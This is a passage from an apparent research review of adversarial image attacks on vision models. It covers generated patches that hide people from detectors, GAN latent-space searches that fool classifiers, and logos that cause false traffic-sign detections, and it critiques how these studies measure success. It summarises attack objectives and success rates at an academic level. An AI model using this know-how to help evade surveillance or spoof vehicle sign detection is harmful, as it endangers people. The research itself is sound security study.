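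Lin and colleagues' results fit this view. Their diffusion patch reduced YOLOv4-tiny's AP to 8.45, almost the same as the dog patch's 8.67, although far more people in their survey called their patches natural. Giving up realism barely strengthened the attack in this case. When they removed the text description that guides their generator during the search, the patch lost its natural look, but AP only fell from 8.45 to 8.21. A patch guided by the word "car" reduced AP further, to 7.75.

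Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, made a pattern that looked more natural and evaded detectors better than earlier patches. They optimised the positions of the coloured regions in a camouflage print that covers a shirt and trousers, without using an image generator. When 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts from 1 to 7, the camouflage scored 4.89, significantly above five other adversarial designs. Two ordinary shirts scored 5.05 and 6.08.

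They then tested several designs on simulated people against Faster R-CNN. They counted a success when no "person" box overlapped the true one by more than a cut-off:

| Pattern on the clothes | Success, IoU cut-off 0.1 | Success, IoU cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial camouflage | 99.21% | 99.52% |
| Unconstrained patch (Thys and colleagues), repeated | 72.27% | 85.97% |
| GAN patch (Hu and colleagues, 2021), repeated | 43.66% | 67.40% |
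| Random camouflage | 1.02% | 1.10% |

Of the two older patches, the more natural one is weaker, which fits the trade-off. The camouflage is a clear exception, but the comparison favours it. Hu, Chu and colleagues designed the camouflage for whole garments seen from many angles, while they had to repeat the older patches across the cloth, and they acknowledge that a shirt covered in dog heads looks odd.

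Comparing the two cut-offs also shows a problem with how researchers measure hiding attacks. At 0.5, a detector that draws far too large a box around someone counts as having missed them, even though it has detected a person. The success rate of the GAN patch falls by almost 24 percentage points when such boxes count as detections.

The trade-off also appears within the camouflage method. Hu, Chu and colleagues use a setting that controls how freely the search can change the pattern. Raising it made the attack more successful but made the pattern look less like camouflage. In *DiffPatch*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also write that GANs and diffusion models can produce more natural-looking patches but often fail to balance stealth with attack strength. The evidence supports a trade-off within some methods, but not a fixed relationship between appearance and strength across methods.

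All of these comparisons use undefended detectors, which puts natural-looking patches at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues also tested YOLOv2 with Segment and Complete, a defence that tries to find and remove patches before detection. It raised AP from 2.68 to 24.53 for the unconstrained patch, but only from 12.06 to 16.32 for Hu and colleagues' natural-looking patch, which became the stronger attack. Lin and colleagues suggest that the defence may not recognise other kinds of patch because it was trained on adversarial noise. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of 11 defences, similarly attributes the difficulty of stopping naturalistic patches to their data distribution.

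## Does it matter whether the generator was trained on the target's kind of image?

The logo and dog attacks show that an unmatched generator can fool a detector, but they don't show whether a matched one would do better. Published success rates for the two kinds of generator are hard to compare because they measure different things, and most come from attacks on classifiers rather than detectors.

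### Matched generators: digits and faces

Song and colleagues wanted images that people assign to one class and a classifier assigns to another, so they needed a generator that could draw whichever of the classifier's classes they chose. They used an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as z. The generator trains alongside an auxiliary classifier, a network that learns to predict each image's class.

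Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people read as a 3 and the attacked classifier f reads as an 8. They set the generator's label to 3, draw a random vector z⁰, and adjust z from there to lower

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. With g for the generator, c for the auxiliary classifier and m for the number of entries in z, the three parts are

L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

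L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))

L₀ falls as f becomes more confident that the picture is an 8. L₁ is zero as long as every entry of z stays within ε of its starting value. If ε is 0.1, an entry that has moved by 0.3 adds 0.2 to the sum. Song and colleagues include L₁ because without it the search might always end at the same picture. L₂ rises when the auxiliary classifier no longer classifies the picture as a 3. They hypothesise that this classifier and f are relatively uncorrelated, so a picture can fool f and still pass as a 3.

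The logo attack has no equivalent of L₂, because the picture can show any logo as long as people don't see a sign. A matched attack has to keep the picture in one class while pushing f towards another.

Crowdworkers then labelled the results and could choose "N/A" for pictures that showed no digit. Their majority vote matched the true label on 99.6% of real digits, so careless voting can't explain much of the disagreement over generated ones.

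The "success rate" in this study is the share of images that people labelled as intended, out of those f had already misclassified, so it excludes searches that failed to fool f. The 88.8% against the certified digit classifier is one such rate, based on 1,000 images per digit. The rate was above 80% for most digits but only 57.3% for the digit 1. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so there may be few ways to change it and keep it recognisable.

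Song and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained to resist small perturbations. The table compares their rates with those of attacks that add faint noise to existing images:

| Classifier's task | Small-perturbation attack | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Male or female face (CelebA) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

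They warn that the two columns are not directly comparable. The noise had to be faint but could cause any error, while each generated image had to produce one particular wrong label.

When workers saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out 92.9% of digits altered with enough noise to fool the same classifier about as often as the generated digits did.

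The errors were also fairly specific to the attacked classifier. Song and colleagues took digits that fooled one classifier but that people had labelled as intended, and tested them on five other classifiers, which labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly.

### Why a search of the latent space succeeds

Song and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why such images exist. Suppose f labels an image by the sign of a score s, and this score is roughly linear in z:

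s(g(z)) ≈ w·z + b

If the attacker shifts every entry of z by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 100 entries, each with a weight of 1, a shift of 0.1 per entry raises the score by 10. The small changes add up, as they do when an attacker adds faint noise to thousands of pixels.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the images show, so it should apply to generators of logos as well as digits. But it assumes that the score stays close to linear and that the generator always produces a legitimate image. It gives a reason to expect both kinds of generator to work, but doesn't indicate which would work better.

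### Unmatched generators: faces labelled as aeroplanes and road signs

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, ran the equivalent test with unmatched generators. (This is Hailong Hu, not the Hu who worked on the dog patches.) They trained one StyleGAN on 70,000 photographs of human faces and another on about 352,000 cartoon faces, both at 32 × 32 pixels. They then searched each generator's output for faces that a classifier would assign to a chosen class.

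They attacked two types of network, WideResNet and DenseNet. They trained each on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and separately on a German collection with 43 classes of traffic sign. All four classifiers labelled at least 94% of ordinary test images correctly.

The loss is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class. It has no term to keep z near its starting point or to keep the picture looking like a face. In the white-box tests, the search follows the gradient. In the black-box tests, it tries changes to z and checks the classifier's outputs, using up to 25,000 queries.

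| Classifier | Human faces, white-box | Cartoon faces, white-box | Human faces, black-box | Cartoon faces, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Traffic signs, WideResNet | 100% | 99.07% | 91.86% | 89.07% |
| Traffic signs, DenseNet | 99.77% | 97.44% | 68.60% | 62.09% |

Neither kind of face is consistently better. In the black-box tests, cartoon faces did better against the CIFAR-10 classifiers and human faces against the sign classifiers. Each figure comes from ten searches per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10 and 430 for signs. With samples of that size, only the black-box gap between 83% and 95% is clearly larger than chance.

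The choice of target class affected success far more than the choice of generator. In the black-box attack on the DenseNet sign classifier with either generator, all ten searches succeeded for the easiest signs and only one in ten for the hardest. The generators' average success rates differed by less than seven points.

Hu and Pang also ran a comparison without a generator, using PGD, a standard white-box method, to add faint noise to ordinary pictures of faces. On WideResNet, this succeeded every time for CIFAR-10. For signs, it succeeded 99.30% of the time with human faces and 95.58% with cartoons. The near-perfect white-box rates therefore seem to come more from how easily these classifiers can be pushed towards any label than from any special property of generated faces.

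The generators had a clear advantage only in the black-box attack on signs, where the best of four noise methods reached 26.74%. Even in that attack, the noise methods were limited to faint changes, while the latent search could redraw the whole face.

### Why a classifier is easier to fool this way

Neither dataset has a correct label for a face, so any label the classifier outputs is wrong. Hu and Pang therefore regard an attack that accepts any label as successful from the start, and count only attacks that make the classifier output a chosen class.

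Even an attack that targets a chosen class can succeed when the classifier gives that class a low probability. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is always at least 0.10 with ten classes and at least 0.023 with 43. If a face gets 0.15 for "aeroplane" and about 0.094 for each of the other nine classes, its label is "aeroplane". Hu and Pang's search stops as soon as the chosen class has the highest probability, however low that probability is.

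A detector can reject a picture, and it is trained to reject anything that isn't a labelled object. The logo search therefore had to reach a high confidence, not just a higher score than the other classes.

The published rates fit this account. White-box searches succeeded at least 97% of the time against the classifiers, compared with 67%, 76% and 5% against the three sign detectors. But those studies differ in many other ways. Hu and Pang's own tests are better evidence, since the success rate fell when they added a mechanism for rejecting unfamiliar images to the classifiers.

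Unmatched generators can also attack a classifier when one of its possible outputs is correct. Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, used a generated flower as a patch against a face-recognition classifier. The flower is meant to make the classifier output a chosen identity instead of the person's own, whichever face it appears with. This is closer to the dog patch than to Hu and Pang's attack, because the flower has to outweigh the evidence from the face.

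### Why the success rates can't be compared

CIFAR-10 appears to allow a direct comparison, because researchers have attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers both with generators trained on CIFAR-10 and with generators trained on other kinds of image. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, used a generator trained on CIFAR-10. They searched its latent space without gradients, by keeping the vectors that confused the classifier most, recombining them and adding random changes. They report success rates of up to 75% on CIFAR-10 and up to 35% on handwritten digits, also with a matched generator.

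Hu and Pang's black-box searches reached 83% to 97% on CIFAR-10 with faces, but this doesn't show that unmatched generators work better, because the 35% for digits measures something different. The 35% is a share of all 1.5 million images that the search produced, including early ones that it went on to improve. Hu and Pang count whole searches, so a search that fails on its first thousand images and succeeds on the next counts as a success.

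The definitions of success differ too:

| Study | Generator | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Matched | Of images the classifier got wrong, the share that people label as intended |
| Nesmachnow and Toutouh | Matched | Of images produced during the search, the share that count as attacks |
| Hu and Pang | Unmatched | Of searches, the share that end with the chosen label |

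Nesmachnow and Toutouh describe an adversarial attack as one that causes a wrong label or an ambiguous prediction, in which the top two classes score almost the same. Some generated images may also be ambiguous to people. Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 because crowdworkers find its labels harder to judge than digits. If a generated cat could pass for a dog, the classifier's "dog" label isn't clearly an error.

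Hu and Pang did not ask people to look at their images. That matters less for them, since a face would have to change a great deal before anyone mistook it for an aeroplane. But their loss has no term that keeps the face intact, so some results might not look like any recognisable object.

The studies do show a practical difference in how easily an attacker can get a generator. A matched generator needs training images from the target's domain. Song and colleagues trained theirs on every image in each dataset, including the test images, assuming that attackers can obtain many images. Hu and Pang point out that such data may be hard to get. An attacker can instead download an unmatched generator that somebody else has trained.

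### Dogs, birds and anime faces

Hu and colleagues came closest to comparing image domains for attacks on detectors, by varying the subject of their person-hiding patch. They made patches of a bulbul (a songbird), a penguin and a peacock by changing BigGAN's label, and three more patches with the StyleGAN2 generator of anime faces.

Set beside the dog's AP of 8.67 on YOLOv4-tiny, all of these look much weaker: 24.36 for the bulbul, 19.1 for the penguin, 25.16 for the peacock and 34 to 40 for the anime faces. But they built each bird patch on a different detector, so the bulbul and penguin figures are transfer results. A fairer comparison uses the dog patch built on the same detector:

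| Patch | Built on | AP on YOLOv4-tiny | AP of dog patch built on the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbul | YOLOv2 | 24.36 | 24.89 |
| Penguin | YOLOv3-tiny | 19.1 | 18.61 |
| Peacock | YOLOv4-tiny | 25.16 | 8.67 |
| Anime faces (three patches) | YOLOv4-tiny | 34.34, 36.1, 40.24 | 8.67 |

Two of the three bird patches now do about as well as the dog patch, but the dog patch still does better when each patch is tested on the detector used to build it. On YOLOv2, the dog patch lowers AP to 12.06 and the bulbul patch lowers it to 23.4. On YOLOv3-tiny, the dog patch lowers AP to 10.02 and the penguin patch lowers it to 12.57.

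Some of this advantage may come from extra effort. Hu and colleagues say in a footnote that they "further optimized" the patches in their main table, all dogs, after an initial version of the paper. They don't mention doing so for the birds. The starting vector also matters. Three dog searches on YOLOv4-tiny averaged 14.95, which makes the peacock about 10 points weaker instead of 16, and this comparison relies on a single peacock patch.

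The bird patches also can't show whether the training set matters, because they come from the same BigGAN as the dog patches, with only the label changed. Any difference between the two is due to the picture's subject, the starting vector or the optimisation.

The anime patches do come from a generator with a different training set, and they are the weakest of all. They still have an effect, since a plain grey patch leaves AP at 64.74. One might conclude that drawn faces are a poor choice for hiding people, perhaps because a face is itself evidence of a person. But almost everything else changed along with the training set:

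| | Dog and bird patches | Anime patches |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | BigGAN | StyleGAN2 |
| Training images | ImageNet photographs | Anime characters |
| Numbers in z | 120 | 512 |
| Output size | 128 × 128 | 512 × 512 |

More numbers in z might give the search more freedom, or might make a good vector harder to find. The larger output is unlikely to help much, because Hu and colleagues resize each photograph to 416 × 416. A 512 × 512 patch, which is bigger than the whole resized photograph, must lose most of its detail when shrunk to fit a shirt. Any of these differences, or a less thorough search, could explain the gap between 8.67 and 34.

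### "Matched" means something different for each attack

Even a perfectly controlled experiment would have to deal with conflicting definitions of an adversarial image. Song and colleagues require the image to show one of the classifier's classes, because otherwise people couldn't give it a correct label for the classifier to get wrong. Kotuliak and colleagues require it to show none of the detector's classes, so no image can satisfy both definitions.

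A false-positive attack needs an image in which the detector reports an object that people don't see, so a generator trained on the target's kind of image mostly produces images that don't qualify. If a generator trained on traffic signs draws a convincing danger sign and the detector reports a danger sign, the detector is right. Putting that picture on a billboard could still make a car brake, but the attacker wouldn't have needed to search for it, and a human driver would see a sign too. For this reason, Kotuliak and colleagues recommend unrelated domains, such as a generator of cars against a detector of animals.

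A hiding attack has no such rule. It succeeds when the detector misses the person wearing the patch, and the patch may show anything, including another person. A generator that makes images of people is therefore a legitimate choice, but the detector might draw a box around the person shown on the patch, which would still set off an alarm that reacts to any "person" box.

The loss that Hu and colleagues use penalises the strongest "person" score anywhere in the photograph, so it would discourage a patch that the detector recognises as a person. A search with a generator of people would have to find a picture that a viewer recognises as a person but the detector does not, and that also hides the wearer from the detector. That is harder than finding a suitable picture of a dog, so a matched generator might do worse here for reasons unrelated to how well its images exploit the detector's weaknesses.

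Average precision (AP) could hide the problem. If a box around a printed person fills a fifth of the wearer's box, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.2, so the printed person's box counts as a false positive. That would lower AP and make the patch look more effective.

The distinction is even less useful if the attacker wants to hide every object. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes an attack that uses a frozen generator and resembles the dog attack, but takes all objects in the image into account, not only people. If the detector has a dog class, a generated dog would be another object to hide, and a generator of almost anything the detector recognises would count as matched.

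### What a controlled test would need

A brief search of the literature found no study that varies only the generator's training set. Hu and Pang come closest, because their two face generators share an architecture, an image size and a search method. But the cartoon training set is five times the size of the other, and neither generator was trained on the target's kind of image, so the experiment does not compare a matched generator with a mismatched one.

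A controlled test would train the same generator architecture on several image collections of equal size, each with a different subject, and run the same number of searches on each generator from many random starting vectors. It would also measure how often images generated without a search cause the error, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the subject. For hiding attacks, it would count the people the detector misses at a fixed threshold, so that extra boxes aren't counted as success.

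For false-positive attacks, comparing a generator trained on signs with one trained on logos would mix correct detections with errors. Varying how closely the unmatched training images resemble the target would be more informative. Researchers could, for example, remove red rings and triangles from the logos used for training. If the new generator produced far fewer false signs, that would suggest the attack relies on shapes that logos and signs share. If the success rate stayed the same, the search would have to be finding some other weakness in the detector.

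## Is it what the generated image shows that fools the detector, or only that it covers something?

A patch on a shirt covers part of the wearer, and a detector may miss someone whose chest is behind plain cardboard. To separate the effect of covering from that of the image, researchers replace the image with a blank or random patch. In these comparisons, covering accounts for part of the effect on people, and sometimes for nearly all of the effect on other objects. The rest comes from patterns that the search finds, which seem to have little to do with the dog or flower a viewer sees.

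### Flowers that hide nearby objects

In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) put a single patch in a photograph and tried to make YOLOv3 miss all the objects around it. This is harder than hiding the wearer of a patch.

The first experiment used no generator and adjusted the patch's pixels directly. On a photograph of cyclists and cars, a patch of 80 × 80 pixels, under 4% of the picture, removed every box the detector had drawn. With a patch of 60 × 60 pixels, at least one box remained.

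They then searched two frozen generators. One was a DCGAN, an early and fairly small type of GAN, which they trained on 1,385 photographs of flowers. The other was BigGAN with its label set to "daisy". The DCGAN's flowers got darker as the search went on. BigGAN's daisy ended up completely black, but the patch still hid a person next to it from the detector.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't explain the darkening. The logo and dog attacks limit the latent vector, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe no such limit, so their search may have left the region where the generator produces flowers. Their loss also includes a smoothness term, which favours flat colour.

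They tried two remedies. Mixing random values into the patch turned the DCGAN's flowers into noise, but kept BigGAN's daisies visible on a black background. The second remedy, which worked better, was to randomly change the patch's brightness and contrast and add noise before pasting it. Both generators then kept producing flowers, although with the DCGAN the detector became slightly more confident about nearby objects.

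### Training the generator during the attack

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also trained a DCGAN from scratch while attacking the detector. The flower photographs pull such a generator towards realistic flowers, and the detector's loss pulls it towards images that hide objects. They tried three training schemes:

| How they updated the generator | What the patch looked like | Effect on nearby objects |
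|---|---|---|
| Once per round, from flower training only | Distorted | None |
| Twice per round, from flower training and then from the detector's loss | A flower, but of a changing kind | Lower confidence |
| Once per round, after updating the discriminator and the patch | Not a flower | More boxes removed |

Only the second scheme produced flowers that also affected the detector. Longer training didn't reliably help, since the detector's confidence in one nearby box rose from 0.52 after 2,500 rounds to 0.68 after 5,000.

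### What a black square does

These tests used one photograph. To find patches that work on many, Pavlitskaya and colleagues took COCO photographs containing people, cars or bicycles, built each patch on 1,101 of them and tested it on another 45. The patch stayed in the same position throughout. They also tested a black square:

| Patch | mAP | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 |
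| Black square | 4.2 | 55.2 |
| DCGAN trained during the attack | 3.9 | 46.0 |
| Frozen BigGAN, random values mixed in | 3.8 | 41.8 |
| Frozen DCGAN, random brightness and contrast | 3.8 | 41.2 |
| Daisy made with Hu and colleagues' code | 3.8 | 40.4 |
| Frozen BigGAN, random brightness and contrast (first patch) | 4.4 | 39.3 |
| Frozen BigGAN, random brightness and contrast (second patch) | 4.1 | 32.0 |
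| Direct pixel adjustment, no generator | 3.4 | 28.4 |

The black square lowers mAP as much as the generated patches do, so the drop from 43.8 to about 4 is almost no evidence that the patches' content matters.

For people, the patches do differ in effect. The black square lowers AP by 25 points, and the generated patches lower it by 9 to 23 points more. The black square's drop is about half that of the best generated patch and nearly three-quarters that of the weakest.

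These differences barely affect mAP because it averages over many classes. With the black square, the APs for people, bicycles and cars add up to 58.3, so the mAP of 4.2 must be an average over at least 14 classes. Lowering the AP for people from 55.2 to 32.0 therefore changes mAP by less than two points.

It is less clear why a black square brings the AP of nearly all the other classes close to zero. Many of them may appear only a few times in the 45 photographs, so missing a few objects could be enough. The scores without a patch are also oddly low, at 2.2 for bicycles and 7.9 for cars, even though the photographs were chosen because they contain these objects.

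Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't give the size of the black square either. BigGAN's patches cover about 9.5% of the picture and the DCGAN's about 2.4%. If the square was as large as BigGAN's patches, the DCGAN's flowers hid more people than the square did with a quarter of the area. If it was as small as the DCGAN's, some of BigGAN's advantage over the square comes from covering more of the picture.

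The fairest comparison of frozen and jointly trained generators is between the two DCGAN patches, which scored 41.2 and 46.0 for people. The frozen generator did slightly better, but with one patch from each generator and 45 photographs, the gap could easily be due to chance. Training against the detector helped much more in the study of road posters.

### Blank patches on clothing

Hu and colleagues tested plain and random patches on people's clothes. The last column shows the dog patch built on the detector in that row:

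| Detector | Grey | White | Random | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 69.63 | 75.03 | 12.06 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 74.93 | 73.75 | 34.93 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52 | 66.45 | 78.91 | 10.02 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 72.48 | 76.71 | 22.63 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74 | 59.66 | 75.74 | 8.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 65.40 | 73.00 | 42.47 |

The dog patch lowers AP more than all three controls on every detector, so covering the clothes can't explain most of its effect. Its advantage is smallest on Faster R-CNN. A dog patch built on YOLOv3 has no advantage there, leaving AP at 61.78, about the same as plain grey. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes a similar comparison for cars seen from above, where optimised patches lowered AP significantly more than random patterns.

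In these controls, blank patches leave AP at 60 or more, while the black square reduced mAP to 4.2. Most of this apparent conflict comes from comparing AP for people with mAP over many classes.

The two studies also use different ground truth. Hu and colleagues' AP starts at 100 by construction, while Pavlitskaya and colleagues' AP for people starts at 80.3. The black square reduces Pavlitskaya and colleagues' AP to 69% of its starting value. On the same type of detector, YOLOv3, Hu and colleagues' grey and white clothing patches reduce AP to 74% and 75% of its starting value. The comparison is rough because the two APs measure different things, but it suggests that blank patches had similar effects on person detection in both studies.

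Placement may explain why the generated patches did better on clothing. Hu and colleagues put a patch on every person, and their dog patch reduces YOLOv3's AP to 35% of its original value. Pavlitskaya and colleagues use a single patch in a fixed position, which covers some people and misses others, so it has to affect many detections from a distance. Their generated patches reduce AP to between 40% and 57% of its original value.

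*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It fixes the random seed that determines where patches go, so placement is the same for every patch and the test images differ only in what the patches show.

### A painting as a control

Comparing the patch with a blank one can show that the pattern matters, but testing whether its visible subject matters would require an ordinary picture of the same subject. Hu and colleagues don't report testing either a generated dog chosen without a search or a photograph of a dog.

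Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, came close to such a test. They optimised pixels directly, and their strongest patch against YOLOv2 looked like a scene with people and umbrellas. They compared it with part of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks similar. The table gives AP for people in COCO photographs:

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
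|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Random | 52.0 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| Grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Most effective single colour against YOLOv2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Optimised on the detector in that column | 10.7 | 17.8 | 23.5 |

The painting is slightly more effective than grey on the two YOLO detectors and slightly less effective on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv2, the optimised patch outperforms the painting it resembles by more than 30 points, so the patch's visible subject can't be what makes it work. One painting is a small sample, but the gap is large.

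Wu and colleagues also show that the effect of covering an object depends on its class. On the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC benchmark, a plain grey patch reduced AP below 30 for every class except people and televisions. AP fell from 84.9 to 7.4 for dogs and from 83.3 to 35.8 for people. A patch optimised to hide horses was less effective than plain grey, leaving their AP at 27.9 rather than 22.7. An attack on horses or dogs could therefore look successful even if the search had achieved nothing.

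Covering part of a person doesn't always lower the detector's score, however. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested eleven plain patches, from black to white, by placing them on people for YOLOv7 to detect. The average score was 0.74 with these patches and 0.73 without a patch, while 375 optimised patches lowered it to 0.46.

Bayer and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for what the optimised patches had in common. This method finds a small set of patterns whose weighted sums approximate a collection of images. Patches rebuilt from only two patterns lowered the score to 0.63, and those rebuilt from 256 lowered it to 0.51. So a few broad patterns account for over a third of the effect, but much of it depends on finer detail. These patches didn't come from a generator, so the split might be different for generated images of dogs or flowers.

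### How a patch affects objects it doesn't touch

Covering can't explain why a patch makes a detector miss an object beside it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, showed that even ordinary objects can have this effect. Without any optimisation, they cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another at many positions, and compared the detector's boxes on the objects already there before and after.

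The average overlap between the old and new boxes fell below one half in 20.6% of positions. The figure dropped to 4.5% when the count included only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original boxes, so covering caused most of the disruption, but not all of it.

One example from Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests how this happens. YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. When they blanked out everything except the cat, the label became "cat". When they added random noise outside the cat's box, it became "dog". A detector can use pixels outside a box to compute the box's score, so a patch next to an object can change the object's score.

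*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) replaced the backgrounds of detected objects with scenes such as a beach, a forest or a road, and the detector's confidence changed little on average. If ordinary backgrounds rarely matter, making a patch that removes many nearby boxes probably requires a search for unusual patterns that affect the detector.

### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

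In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a well-known explanation for why the patterns exist. They argue that image collections contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, and that a classifier learns them because they improve its accuracy.

They define a feature as any function f that gives an image a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

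E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is useful but *non-robust* if an attacker can reverse this agreement with a small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real images. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, added faint noise that made a classifier classify it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a human. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

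The noise must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats, because otherwise the new classifier should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, it reached 63.3% with randomly chosen false labels and 43.7% when every class had its own fixed false label, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. A classifier trained on the original images reached 95.3%.

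If the same idea applies to detectors, a logo can contain patterns that predict a sign, and a dog patch can contain patterns that predict the absence of a person. The dog patch case is plausible because detectors learn to give low confidence to regions without labelled objects. But Ilyas and colleagues tested only classifiers and faint noise, so applying their explanation to visible patches on detectors is an inference.

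Adversarial examples may also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that non-robust features are useful at all, on the grounds that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

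Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch lowered AP to 10.7 on the detector used to build it, and to 7.5 on a version they had retrained from scratch. If the patch relied on a weakness specific to one set of weights, retraining should have removed most of its effect. Both versions had apparently learned similar patterns, though they also shared an architecture. Generated images may transfer less well between models, since most of the digits that fooled one of Song and colleagues' classifiers did not fool others.

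### Overconfidence far from the training data

Another explanation is that networks become confident when they see something very unlike their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for a common type of classifier. These classifiers divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a linear function in each. If we multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, it eventually stays in one region, where the score of each class k is

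score = aₖα + bₖ

As α grows, the score of the class with the largest aₖ moves further ahead of the others. For example, if two classes have scores of 2α and α, the first has a probability of 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. Under a mild condition, the highest probability approaches 100% for almost every starting input.

This is a weak explanation for logos and flowers. Pixel values have a fixed range, so α can't grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The theorem also concerns classifiers, which can't reject an image as a detector can. A hiding attack has to lower the detector's confidence that a person is present, so high confidence on strange inputs would help only if the detector assigned it to background.

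### Mistakes on ordinary objects

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues, 2020) showed that detectors report objects outside their list of classes as known ones, often with very high confidence. One reason may be the detection threshold. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), developers usually pick the threshold that gives the best mAP on a test set of known classes, which needn't be a good one for rejecting unknown objects.

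Lau and colleagues collected such mistakes from unaltered photographs. They ran EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on COCO, on about 1.9 million images and looked for wrong detections with a confidence above 0.8. They found at least one in 43,860 images, roughly 2% of the collection. Human annotators then removed wrong labels and unclear objects, leaving 7,934 images. In these, the detector labels a shark as an aeroplane, a coin as a clock and yellow petals as bananas.

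EfficientDet-D7's mAP is 53.4 on COCO and 13.6 on these images. The drop is partly by design, because Lau and colleagues selected images that this detector got wrong. But they didn't use YOLOv3 to select images, and its mAP also fell, from 33.0 to 10.0. Different detectors therefore make some of the same mistakes.

Lau and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pieces within an object's box until the object's shape was barely recognisable. The detector's confidence fell only modestly, and it still labelled the shark an aeroplane. This suggests that local texture and small parts can be enough for a detection, even when the overall shape is wrong.

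This is the best-supported explanation for false sign detections. If detectors already make confident mistakes on unaltered photographs, a search through thousands of logos has a good chance of finding more, and a logo may need only a few sign-like parts. But Lau and colleagues excluded drawings and pictures on billboards, so they didn't test the kind of object a logo attack uses.

Their results are less informative about hiding people, because they deliberately left out missed objects, which they found were common, especially in crowded scenes. A shark that looks like an aeroplane gives the detector evidence for the wrong class, whereas a dog patch has to outweigh the evidence from a person's still-visible head, arms and legs.

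## Does the attack work on detectors the attacker cannot inspect?

The logo and dog searches require the detector's weights. An attacker without them can build the image using a detector they do have and hope it also fools the target, or send the target many trial images and use its outputs to guide the search.

### How often false signs transfer

Kotuliak and colleagues built logos on each of their three sign detectors and tested them on the other two. The table gives the share that transferred:

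| Built on | Tested on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Tested on Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | Tested on SSD MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | – | 64.36% | 16.83% |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 50.88% | – | 28.07% |
| SSD MobileNet | 21.43% | 39.29% | – |

Logos transfer best between the two versions of Faster R-CNN, which Kotuliak and colleagues expected because the two share much of their architecture. All three detectors also learned from the same dataset, which probably helped. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that attacks on detectors transfer better the more training data two models share. An attacker can't count on shared training data if a carmaker trains its detector on private images.

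Kotuliak and colleagues don't report the number of logos, but the percentages are consistent with 101, 57 and 28 logos for the three rows. If those counts are right, 39.29% is 11 of 28 logos, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. That interval is too wide to show whether logos transfer better from SSD MobileNet than to it.

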